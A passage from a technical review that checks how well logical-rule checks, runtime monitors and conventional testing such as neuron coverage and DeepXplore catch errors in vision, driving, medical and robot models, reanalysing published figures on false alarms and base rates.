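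Tests outside computer vision included models that fill in missing facts in a database of family relations. One model, CompGCN, ranked the right answers higher than UniKER did, a model that combines learning with logical rules. Yet CompGCN broke the rules without exceptions an average of 426 times per rule, compared with 62.5 for UniKER. The results varied widely between rules. Under one rule, if X is the brother of Y and Y is the sister of Z, then X is the brother of Z. CompGCN broke this rule in 1,160 of 4,626 cases and UniKER in 35 of 3,158. CompGCN did better on a similar rule about aunts, breaking it in 6 of 662 cases, compared with 27 of 1,013 for UniKER.

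Dankworth and colleagues compute the share of picture-rule pairs in which the rule is satisfied, but they don't use it to judge their networks. A network that relies on a shortcut can get a high share if the rules' premises are never true.

### Ranking pictures to find odd cases

The background causes the same problem in finding the worst pictures. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore left out every pixel with an alarm value of 0.001 or less and ranked the pictures by the average alarm value of the remaining pixels. Suppose that in a picture of 160,000 pixels, 800 have the value 0.8, another 800 have 0.01 and the rest have 0.0001. Leaving out the pixels with the value 0.0001 raises the picture's average from 0.004 to 0.405.

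This ranking favours small, strong breaches. A picture with ten pixels at 0.9 and nothing else above the cut-off would rank above the one with 800 pixels at 0.8. That may suit a search for oddities, but the ranking is a poor guide to how serious a fault is.

When they inspected the lowest-scoring pictures by eye, Schwalbe and colleagues found three kinds of fault:

- Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person whom an obstacle, or the person's own limbs, split into separate parts. A leg on the far side of a post then lay outside the box. The detector had found the person, so a test that only counts misses might record no error.
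- Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse the features of people with those of animals and puppets, although the confusion may lie in the probes and not in the detector.
- EfficientDet D1 missed people whose faces were only slightly covered.

The inspection identified kinds of fault but did not measure how often they occur. A similar inspection of randomly chosen pictures would be needed to show how much the ranking helped. The findings suggest repairs, and Schwalbe and colleagues propose adding training pictures in which an obstacle visually splits a person into parts. They leave for later work the question of how much a network improves when developers train it further on cases where it broke the rules.

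### Six video models and 243 rules

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) checked six video models without probes, using the driving dataset whose 243 rules relate 41 output labels. The models share one detection framework and differ in how they combine successive frames. For each box, a model gives every label a confidence, and the labels above a threshold make up its prediction. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule at a threshold of 0.1, and the share reached 99% at a threshold of 0.9.

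The share is high because a prediction counts as a violation if it breaks even one rule. If each rule failed independently in 1% of predictions, 91% of predictions would break at least one. The models' predictions broke roughly two rules each, which is 0.8% of the rules. If Giunchiglia and colleagues had averaged over the rules instead, the same models would have scored about 0.99, much like the two pedestrian detectors.

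The results also depend on the kind of rule. In 214 of the rules, two labels exclude each other, as "red" and "green" do for a traffic light. Another 27 require a box with a given label to have at least one other label from a list. For example, whatever is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Of the last two rules, one requires every box to have an agent label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and the other requires every agent except a traffic light to have a location label. A box with no label above the threshold breaks both of these rules and no others.

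Most of the breaches are probably boxes with too few labels rather than descriptions of impossible scenes. Raising the threshold removes labels, so it cannot add clashes between labels that exclude each other, yet the share of breaches went up. The share also depends on how many low-confidence boxes the count includes, and detectors of this type propose many.

At a threshold of 0.5, each of the six models labelled at least one traffic light both red and green. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) gives the lowest share of breaches as 89%. It also shows a model that labels a light correctly as red and, one frame later, as both red and green. For a car, such a contradiction is much worse than a missing location, but the share of breaches counts both equally.

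More accurate models didn't necessarily break fewer rules. A model called RCGRU had a mean average precision of 30.78, compared with 27.57 for C2D, but a larger share of its predictions broke a rule. The 2023 paper describes a similar result in medicine, using separate models trained to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten years. The risk can't fall as the period gets longer. Predictions from logistic regression and random forests broke this rule at least once for about 20% of patients. Predictions from neural networks and XGBoost, another common method, did so for over 99%. The random forests broke the rule least often, although they were the least accurate at predicting the five-year risk.

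### When the human labels break a rule

The human labels in ROAD-R break none of the 243 rules, but only because Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped every rule that the labels broke. For example, they dropped the rule that nothing can move both towards the car and away from it, because some boxes carried both labels by mistake. The check therefore can't catch a model that has learned to repeat this mistake.

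Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024), in *ROAD-Waymo*, used rules to correct a dataset's labels. They adapted the rules to a larger American dataset, which gave them 251 rules, and checked the human annotations against these before training any model, so the check needed no neural network or probes. They sent each violation back to the annotators, and after four rounds none remained. This led to corrections in 6,276 tube annotations, in a dataset of about 54,000 tubes. A tube is a sequence of boxes that follows one road user through a video.

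When the labels break a rule, the rule itself may also be wrong. Delplanque and colleagues deliberately included the rule "if Y is the son of X, then X is the father of Y". The family data contradicted it in 46.7% of the cases they could evaluate, because X may be the mother. Checking a rule against the labels first can therefore reveal that it is wrong before anyone blames a network for breaking it.

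### What enforcing the rules gains

Giunchiglia and colleagues also tried to reduce rule violations in the six video models by adding the rules to the training loss. Accuracy usually rose, but the number of predictions that broke a rule did not drop significantly.

A solver can remove every breach by replacing the labels predicted for each box with the nearest set that satisfies all 243 rules, which takes about a millisecond per box. All six models became less accurate when the solver changed as few labels as possible. When it instead prioritized changing the labels that a model predicts less reliably, mean average precision rose by at most 0.18 points. This second method therefore removed breaches from over 90% of the models' predictions with almost no change in accuracy, which is further evidence that most of the breaches had little to do with the errors that the accuracy score measures.

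The best combination of a rule-based loss and later correction raised the score by 0.19 to 1.38 points, depending on the model. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Giunchiglia and colleagues report the best of several settings for each model. On ROAD-Waymo, Khan and colleagues had mixed results with a rule-based loss. The Gödel version raised the test score for locations from 15.72 to 16.89 but lowered the score for actions from 16.00 to 15.66. It also made training take about 2.75 times as long.

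### Pictures that almost satisfy a rule

An ordinary test set may contain few hard negatives, which are pictures that narrowly fail a rule, so a model can do well on it without having learned the rule. *COCOLogic-V2* (2026) includes hard negatives in its tests of models that classify pictures by logical rules. The models had their best overall results on two rules, "Surf Trip" and "Herd Alone", but did about as well as guessing on the hard negatives for those rules. They did best on the hard negatives for "Empty Seat", where recognising a person is enough to tell that the rule fails.

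Some of the models were concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then base their answer on those concepts alone. Several of these received object counts directly from a detector, but the counts were too noisy to give them much advantage on the rules that require counting. Noisy counts would also affect a rule check that depends on them, even if the rule is simple.

### Encoder or head?

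A breach of the leg rule suggests that the fault lies after the layer that the probe reads. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) tried to locate faults more directly in ResNet18, an image classifier. They divided it into an encoder, which turns a picture into 512 numbers, and a head, a single layer that turns those numbers into a class. Engineers can repair a fault in the head by retraining the head alone, but a change to the encoder also requires a new head.

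The method uses CLIP, a vision-language model, as a reference. A fitted map translates ResNet18's 512 numbers into CLIP's vector space, and CLIP classifies the result. Suppose ResNet18 classifies a ship as a dog. If CLIP classifies the translated numbers as a ship, the encoder kept enough information and the fault is in the head. If CLIP classifies them as a frog, the fault is in the encoder. A picture with both faults counts as an encoder fault.

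ResNet18 misclassified 163 of the 5,000 test pictures in RIVAL10, a dataset with ten classes such as trucks, ships and cats. The method works only if CLIP classifies the original picture correctly, which it did for 145 of the 163. The method attributed 61 of these errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. One attack, which makes tiny changes to pictures to fool the network, caused ResNet18 to misclassify every picture, and the method attributed a much larger share of those errors, 93%, to the encoder.

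Hu and colleagues then looked for the concepts involved, using simple rules that compare two concepts. One such rule is that a picture of a truck should match "metallic" better than "ears". Among the misclassified trucks, they found 8 encoder faults and 14 head faults. Ten relevant comparisons held at rates that differed by 25 to 45 percentage points between the encoder faults and the correctly classified trucks, and eight of the ten involved wheels or text. Hu and colleagues infer that the network has particular trouble with these two concepts. But there were only eight encoder faults, so a single picture changes a rate by 12.5 percentage points, and several comparisons with "text" often failed even on trucks that the network classified correctly.

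To test the method, Hu and colleagues randomised the weights of a few neurons in ResNet18, then checked where the method located the resulting errors.

| Damaged part | Encoder faults | Head faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual Block 3, treated as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Residual Block 3, treated as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

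The method located 91% of the errors correctly when the damage was spread throughout the encoder, and 98% when it was in the head. But when the damage was confined to Residual Block 3, a group of layers inside the encoder, the method wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the head. Moving the boundary so that this block belonged to the head reduced the share of errors attributed to the encoder from 28% to 10%, as it should. Hu and colleagues suggest that moving the boundary could help locate faults layer by layer. Because the method can mistake encoder faults for head faults, some of the 84 head faults it found in the undamaged network may have started in the encoder.

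One possible explanation is that the damage changed the 512 numbers in a way that disrupted ResNet18's head but not CLIP. The method would then report a head fault even though the head was unchanged. The test was also crude. Damage throughout the encoder or in the head made the network misclassify more than 4,600 pictures, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Locating damage that severe is weak evidence that the method can locate the subtler faults behind 163 errors.

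Dependence on CLIP also limits the method. When Hu and colleagues changed the brightness of the pictures, the version of CLIP they used classified only 14.8% of them correctly, so the method could not analyse most errors on these pictures.

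## How many errors do rule checks catch at runtime, and how many alarms are false?

Once a network is in use, nobody inspects each picture, so a rule check has to turn its score into an alarm. Few experiments have measured how accurate these alarms are. Rules about concepts that the network does not output catch some errors, usually with many false alarms. Rules about only the network's outputs raise few false alarms, but nobody has measured how many errors they miss.

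### Missed people

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule that body parts belong to a person on 2,693 COCO photographs, each showing at least one person. Their pixel monitor is meant to detect pixels on people the detector missed. Its AUC was 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.84 to 0.85 for EfficientDet D1. These values are high partly because most other pixels show background, which rarely produces a body-part reading. The AUC for telling faulty pictures from sound ones was lower, at 0.62 to 0.70, because the sound pictures also contain people.

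The table gives the whole-picture results for six versions of the monitor, which use Boolean, Łukasiewicz or product logic, with or without calibrated probes. Schwalbe and colleagues chose the alarm threshold for the "best" scores using the test pictures, so a monitor in use would probably do somewhat worse. The last three rows show the scores a program would get by raising an alarm on every picture.

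| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.62–0.63 | 0.67–0.70 |
| F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.14–0.30 | 0.41–0.59 |
| Best F1 | 0.455–0.466 | 0.749–0.755 |
| Best F0.1 | 0.42–0.49 | 0.90 |
| Best F10 | 0.975 | 0.993 |
| F1, alarm on every picture | 0.434 | at most about 0.75 |
| F0.1, alarm on every picture | 0.28 | at most about 0.60 |
| F10, alarm on every picture | 0.975 | at most 0.993 |

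A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad F_{10} = \frac{101\,p}{100\,p+1}.$$

Schwalbe and colleagues give a base rate of 27.7% without naming the detector, but it fits only Mask R-CNN. At that rate, flagging everything gives an F10 of 0.975, exactly the best value for all six versions on Mask R-CNN. For EfficientDet D1, they report a recall of at least 0.98 at a precision of at least 0.60. With a base rate of 27.7%, the false alarm rate would be about 25% or less, and any ROC curve through such a point would have an AUC of at least 0.73. The reported AUC is no higher than 0.70, so 27.7% does not fit EfficientDet D1.

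The base rate for EfficientDet D1 must therefore be higher. It can't be much above 0.60, because a monitor with its threshold at 0 flags everything, and its best F10 must be at least as high as its F10 at that threshold. If the ROC curve is concave, the base rate is at least about 0.47. A monitor that flags everything would then have an F1 between 0.64 and 0.75.

On Mask R-CNN, the best F1 is thus only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the F1 from flagging every picture, and the best F10 is no higher. On EfficientDet D1, the gain in F1 is between almost zero and 0.12. Flagging every picture may do as well as the recall of 0.98 at a precision of 0.60 that Schwalbe and colleagues call an acceptable balance.

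The monitor detects errors better than chance, most clearly at strict thresholds. On EfficientDet D1, it reached a precision of at least 0.95 at a recall of at least 0.1. If half of the 2,693 pictures were faulty, the monitor could flag about 142 pictures, 135 of them correctly, whereas 142 pictures chosen at random would include about 71 faulty ones. But it would miss more than 1,200 other faulty pictures. That could suit an engineer looking for examples to study, but not a car that relies on the monitor to catch missed pedestrians. On Mask R-CNN, the best F0.1 of 0.49 suggests that only about half the alarms are right, even at a strict threshold.

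Fuzzy logic helped most when the threshold wasn't tuned. At a threshold of 0.5, it raised the F1 score on Mask R-CNN from 0.14 with Boolean logic to as much as 0.30, but flagging everything scores 0.43. With tuned thresholds, the logics differed little.

### Invented people

The reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, is meant to catch person boxes with no person in them. Schwalbe and colleagues counted a box as wrong if its confidence was above 0.5 and the annotators' boxes covered less than 20% of it. The rule ranked boxes well, with an AUC of about 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and 0.89 to 0.99 for EfficientDet D1, but the best F1 was only 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.12 for EfficientDet D1.

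The F1 is low because the base rates are low, at 1.60% and 0.03%. On Mask R-CNN, the best F0.1 was 0.17. F0.1 is close to precision unless recall is very low, so more than four in five alarms must have been false at the threshold with the best F1.

This rule improves on flagging everything by much more than the rule about missed people does. Flagging every Mask R-CNN box would give an F1 of 0.03 and an F10 of 0.62, while the rule's best values are 0.25 and 0.85. For EfficientDet D1, flagging every box would give an F1 of 0.0006. So this rule is far more informative about errors, despite its lower F1.

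The results for EfficientDet D1 may be based on very few errors, because 10,000 boxes would contain only about three wrong ones. This may also explain why Boolean logic (AUC 0.986) did better than Łukasiewicz logic (AUC 0.889) on this model. Schwalbe and colleagues add that the monitor did poorly on very small boxes and much better on larger ones.

### Rules about outputs alone

Rules about a network's outputs, which need no probes, can also serve as monitors. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues call these rules model assertions in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020). An assertion is code that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a suspected error is. A developer might write one to catch a car that briefly vanishes from a video and then returns. Each of the six assertions in their tests took at most 60 lines of code.

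To measure precision, Kang and colleagues drew 50 random alarms for each assertion and checked by hand whether the model's output was wrong.

| What the assertion requires | Alarms with a wrong model output |
|---|---|
| A face in a TV news scene keeps the same identity, gender and hair colour | 50 of 50 |
| A heart rhythm does not change and change back within 30 seconds | 50 of 50 |
| Three vehicle boxes do not overlap heavily | 50 of 50 |
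| Boxes from a laser scanner match boxes from a camera | 49 of 50 |
| A vehicle does not vanish briefly | 48 of 50 |
| A vehicle does not appear only briefly | 44 of 50 |

With samples of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the last assertion's precision is about 76% to 94%, and an assertion with a perfect score could have a true precision as low as about 93%. The eight false alarms for the two assertions about brief changes came from mistakes by the code that matches vehicles from frame to frame.

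These precisions are far higher than those of the body-part rules, but the tests were also easier in one respect, because even a random alarm is often right when errors are common. Researchers already knew that the TV segments were problematic, and the vehicle detector for the video, trained on still photographs, had a mean average precision of only 34.4. Kang and colleagues did not check a matching sample of outputs without alarms, so nobody can compare the precisions with the base rate of errors.

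They also did not measure recall. If the detector misses a car in every frame, the assertion about brief gaps can't catch the error, because the car never appears in the detector's output. The leg rule could catch a similar miss if the network represents a leg and the probe detects it. Comparing the camera with a laser scanner could also catch such errors, but only on a vehicle that has both.

Assertions can find errors that the network makes with high confidence. For each of the three video assertions, Kang and colleagues took the ten most confident errors it found and compared their confidence with that of all boxes. Some reached the 94th percentile, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when confidence is low would have missed them. A vanished car has no box, and therefore no confidence, so for these errors they used the average confidence of the neighbouring boxes.

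### Comparing a picture with earlier errors

Hu and colleagues built a monitor that learns its patterns from earlier errors instead of using a fixed rule from an expert. It uses the same kind of concept comparison as their method for locating faults, such as "metallic" against "ears". For each class, they recorded which of 324 comparisons usually hold when ResNet18 is right and which usually hold when it is wrong. At runtime, a picture triggers an alarm if its comparisons overlap more with the pattern for wrong answers than with the pattern for right ones. They used three quarters of the test pictures to build the patterns and the rest to test them.

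They tested the monitor on ordinary misclassifications and on adversarial inputs, which are pictures with tiny changes meant to fool the network. PGD, FAB and FGSM are methods for finding such changes. The table gives the totals over all ten classes.

| Error type | Detected | Sound pictures without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limited change to each pixel | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB | 68.3% | 95.0% |
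| FGSM | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD, limited total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The 9.7% is less serious than it looks because ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those pictures correctly, which left few errors to catch. The base rate is a bigger problem. Hu and colleagues made one altered picture for every unaltered one. At that ratio, about 80% of the alarms for the mixture of attacks would be correct. If attackers altered only 1 in 100 pictures, about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

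The figures for ordinary misclassifications contradict each other. The total is 16.3%, but the monitor detected at least 50% in every class and 100% in three (planes, cats and birds). A total over the same pictures can't be lower than the lowest class. The second column has a similar problem. Its total of 95.1% is higher than the value for every class except birds, and the figure for horses and similar animals is only 7.7%. In the introduction, Hu and colleagues put detection accuracy at about 80% for both adversarial inputs and misclassifications. They attribute the low total to the small number of misclassified pictures, but that doesn't explain why it is lower than the figure for every class. They may have calculated the total differently, perhaps with one pair of patterns for all classes.

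Both sets of figures are uncertain because only about 41 of ResNet18's 163 misclassified pictures, roughly four per class, were left for the runtime test. Both also imply that most alarms are false. The total row implies that about 7 of 66 alarms would be right, and the unweighted average of the classes (74% detection and a 28% false alarm rate) implies about 30 of 366. Precision would therefore be 8% to 11%, compared with 3% if every picture were flagged.

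Running CLIP itself on each picture would do much better. CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 pictures that ResNet18 got wrong, and made about 60 errors on the full test set of 5,000. Raising an alarm whenever CLIP and ResNet18 disagree would therefore catch at least 89% of ResNet18's errors, with about 42 false alarms and a precision of about 78%. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too slow to run alongside the network. Their monitor uses only the fitted map and stored patterns, which avoids running CLIP but loses most of the accuracy.

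### Monitors without rules

The simplest alternative to a rule is to raise an alarm when the network's confidence is low. For a classifier, this is usually its confidence in the class it chose. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and reports that more elaborate scores rarely predict errors better than this confidence. In a benchmark on medical images that differed from the training data, no score was best in every setting.

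Confidence is less useful for finding missed objects. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a detector that misses an object may not propose any box for it, so there is no confidence to measure. A probe can still respond because it reads an earlier layer.

Out-of-distribution monitors are instead designed to detect inputs unlike the training data. Many of them also rely on the network's confidence, which fails when the network has high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a small classifier trained only on cars and trucks. Its confidence scores for pictures of dogs overlapped entirely with those for trucks, so no threshold could separate dogs from trucks.

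A network can also be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned limits. The second checks whether brightness, saturation and two other image properties are within the usual range of the training pictures. The third checks whether values just before the network's output are within ranges seen in correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test pictures. The table converts the results into the measures used above.

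| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Values before the output | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Random alarms would have a precision of 20%, so the monitors for position and image properties predicted errors hardly better than chance. Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they raised an alarm on 41% of all pictures, and the same number of random alarms would have caught 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that false alarms are still too frequent for safety-critical use.

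On degraded pictures, the monitor for image properties often rejected nearly everything. At the mildest level of random noise, it caught every error by flagging 99.8% of the pictures. At the strongest noise level, only 36% of the alarms from the monitor for values before the output were right. This is worse than chance, since the network was wrong on 81.6% of the pictures. Concept probes also read values inside the network, so a rule check that uses them may have the same weakness.

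Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) provide the closest comparison with the body-part rule in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They looked for missed people in the same 2,693 COCO photographs, but with the detector YOLOv8l, and counted a photograph as a failure if the detector missed anyone. Three out-of-distribution monitors had an AUC of 0.525 to 0.543, little better than guessing. Their own monitor, which compares the detector's activations with those of the general-purpose image network DINO, reached 0.929. They trained it on about 58,000 photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone.

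The body-part rule scores between these results, at 0.62 to 0.70. The comparison is rough because the detectors and the definitions of a fault differ, but these differences probably don't fully explain a gap as large as 0.23. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on the detector's past mistakes, whereas the rule check uses labels for body parts but not for mistakes. Their monitor must also run DINO on every picture, which adds considerable computing time.

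Most of its advantage seems to come from combining those labels with activations from both networks. A monitor that used the same labels but only DINO's activations did much worse. Performance hardly changed when Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the final comparison in their own monitor with an ordinary small network.

They also measured what share of people the detector found after discarding every picture that triggered an alarm, with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining pictures, compared with 64.3% in all pictures. The share rose because many of the pictures with missed people were discarded, not because the monitor found those people. On pictures of rain, snow and fog, the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%.

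### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Acting on alarms does more good than harm only when precision is above $k/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the harm from acting on a false alarm divided by the benefit from acting on a correct one. This threshold is 50% when $k=1$ and 95% when $k=19$. The body-part rule has a precision of 95% at its strict setting on EfficientDet D1.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated robots that follow written instructions, using a network that turns camera images into movements. A monitor can stop an attempt early so that the robot starts again. One monitor raises an alarm when the robot's hand has not moved much for a while. In one set of tests, 13.7% of attempts failed, and this monitor caught 88% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 7.25%. About two thirds of its alarms were therefore correct, a much higher share than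 for most of the monitors above.

Acting on the alarms was still worse than ignoring them. Failed attempts ran for 220 steps, and the alarm came on average at step 133, so a correct alarm saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 of a restart in the cost model. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 restarts, because it ended an attempt that would have succeeded and the next attempt could fail. This makes $k$ about 14, so the precision would have to be 93%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues express the same limit as a false alarm rate of 1.01%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit would be only about 3%.

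The usual detection measures did not reveal this problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged 15 combinations of monitor and test set by five criteria for accuracy and timing. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 cases, but none of the 15 combinations lowered the cost compared with never intervening. These counts overlap, so they are not independent tests. The detection scores were good partly because every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so an attempt's length revealed its result. When the researchers used only the early part of each attempt, the AUC of the monitor for lack of movement dropped from 0.979 to 0.637.

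When the robot responded to an alarm by releasing its grip and backing off instead of restarting, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but there was still no clear saving in the main tests. In tests with deliberately weakened robots, which failed more often, one monitor reduced costs in three of six cases. The exact numbers depend on the simulator and on assumed costs, and none of the monitors checked rules about concepts. In a car, a false alarm may do far less harm than a correct one prevents, so a much lower precision would be acceptable.

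A threshold may also produce more false alarms in use than it did when it was set. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their thresholds to give a false alarm rate of 5% on separate validation data. On new data, the rate rose to about 7% for the monitor for lack of movement and to 26.5% for one that uses the network's activations. This is another reason to treat the best scores of Schwalbe and colleagues as upper limits.

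When people have to respond to alarms, frequent false ones can make them stop paying attention. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, describes this as one of the main problems of monitoring machine learning in practice. It also points out that an engineer can't work out what to do from a statistical alarm alone. For example, a sudden drop in visits by younger users may come from a harmless advertising campaign, a real change in behaviour or a broken data feed. An alarm from a rule check is more specific, such as a leg in the lower left of the picture with no person around it. This should help people respond, but none of the experiments above tested whether it does.

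False alarms matter less when engineers use the alarms to improve a network rather than to stop a machine. Kang and colleagues used their assertions to choose which video frames people should label for further training. The detector reached the same accuracy with 40% fewer labels than when they chose frames at random or by low confidence, though they ran each trial only twice.

They also retrained it on 1,000 frames without new human labels. Of these frames, 750 had triggered the assertion about vanishing vehicles, and their software filled in the missing boxes from neighbouring frames. Mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9. The same approach raised the score of a camera detector for self-driving cars from 10.6 to 14.1, but it raised the accuracy of a heart rhythm classifier only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

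## What does conventional testing find, and what does it miss?

Conventional testing can measure how often a network is wrong, which a rule check can't do. The basic form of conventional testing is held-out testing, which uses a labelled test set.

### How much does a clean test result prove?

Suppose a network fails on an unknown share $p$ of all cases. The probability that it passes $n$ independent test cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a result would have had a probability of only 5%:

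$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a network passes $n$ independent test cases without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. A thousand cases without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that a network fails less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about 3 million cases without a failure.

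The bound holds only if the test cases are independent and resemble those the network will process in use. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so 3,000 frames from 100 short clips may provide little more evidence than 100 independent cases. The bound would then be close to 3%, not 0.1%. The bound also doesn't hold if developers used the test set to choose between versions of the network, because they would tend to pick one that happened to do well on it.

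Testing also depends on correct labels. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) inspected ten test photographs labeled by humans as showing a person with glasses and wavy hair, but on which their classifiers disagreed. One person had no glasses and four did not have wavy hair.

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound applies only to the average failure rate over all cases. Suppose 1 picture in 10,000 shows someone in a wheelchair crossing a snowy road at night, and the network always misses this person. That adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and a random test set of 1,000 pictures has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such picture. To bound the failure rate on this combination at 1%, a tester needs 300 such pictures with no failures, and collecting them would take about 3 million random pictures. Testers can look for such pictures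 deliberately, but someone must think of the combination first, and ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations.

### Neuron coverage

Software testers partly address this problem by measuring which lines of a program their tests have run, because a line that no test runs may hide a bug. This doesn't work for neural networks, because almost any input runs all the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that ten random inputs ran every line of code for all 15 of their networks.

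They proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" in place of "for some", but the text and the experiments use "for some".) Here $N$ is the set of all neurons, and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each layer. Take a toy network with six neurons and two test pictures:

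| Neuron | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

At a threshold of 0.5, picture A activates three of the six neurons (1, 2 and 6), so coverage is 50%. Picture B adds neuron 3 and raises coverage to 67%. A tester would then look for a picture that activates neuron 4 or 5. The same two pictures give 83% coverage at a threshold of 0.25 and 33% at 0.75, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without its threshold.

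### Disagreement as a test oracle

Coverage can help testers choose inputs, but it doesn't show whether the outputs are right. This is the test-oracle problem, and it is worst for generated inputs, which nobody has labelled. Pei and colleagues avoided labels by comparing the outputs of several networks trained for the same task, which software engineers call differential testing. If the outputs for an input differ, at least one of them is probably wrong.

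DeepXplore, the program that Pei and colleagues wrote, starts from an input that all the networks assign to the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ at random and changes the input $x$ step by step to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

$F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence in class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The first two terms push network $j$ away from the original class while keeping the other networks on it. The last term raises coverage, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. Pei and colleagues also restricted how the input could change, for example to making the whole picture brighter or darker.

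DeepXplore tested three networks on each of five datasets, including digits, photographs, road scenes and malware. From 2,000 starting inputs, it produced between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. In one, a driving network correctly steered left in a road scene but steered right, into the guardrail, when the scene was slightly darker.

Whether coverage helped is less clear. In three runs on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues compared DeepXplore with and without the coverage term. The term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and lowered the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the inputs became more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average distance between a generated picture and its starting picture. That distance grows when the pictures are more distorted, even if the faults have the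 same cause.

Differential testing can't find a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider such mistakes unlikely, but they become more likely as cases get harder. If three pedestrian detectors each miss 40% of heavily obscured pedestrians, all three will miss the same pedestrian 6.4% of the time even if their errors are independent. Networks trained on the same data may also learn the same shortcut, which would make shared errors more common.

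### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage on eight networks that classify pictures or steer a car. They altered sets of 100 test pictures with two standard adversarial attacks, to which they added a term that spreads activation over more neurons. By varying the term's strength, they produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage. They then compared each set's coverage with the share of its pictures that fooled the network.

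Of 64 combinations of network, attack and coverage threshold, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more), while 33 showed a negative one. Both strong correlations came from one digit classifier under one attack, and the same classifier's correlations at those thresholds were slightly negative under the other attack. On average, the attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the extra term and 35% with the term at its greatest strength.

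Higher coverage also made the tests worse in other ways. The pictures usually looked less natural, and the network's answers became less varied. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 correctly classified pictures of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of all pictures as 8, the digit that already tends to activate the most neurons.

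These results are strong evidence against using coverage as a goal when generating adversarial inputs, but weaker evidence about its other uses. The coverage term and the attack change the same pixels, so some of the drop in success may come from interference between them. All the faults were also adversarial, so the experiment doesn't show whether a set of ordinary street scenes with higher coverage would reveal more missed pedestrians.

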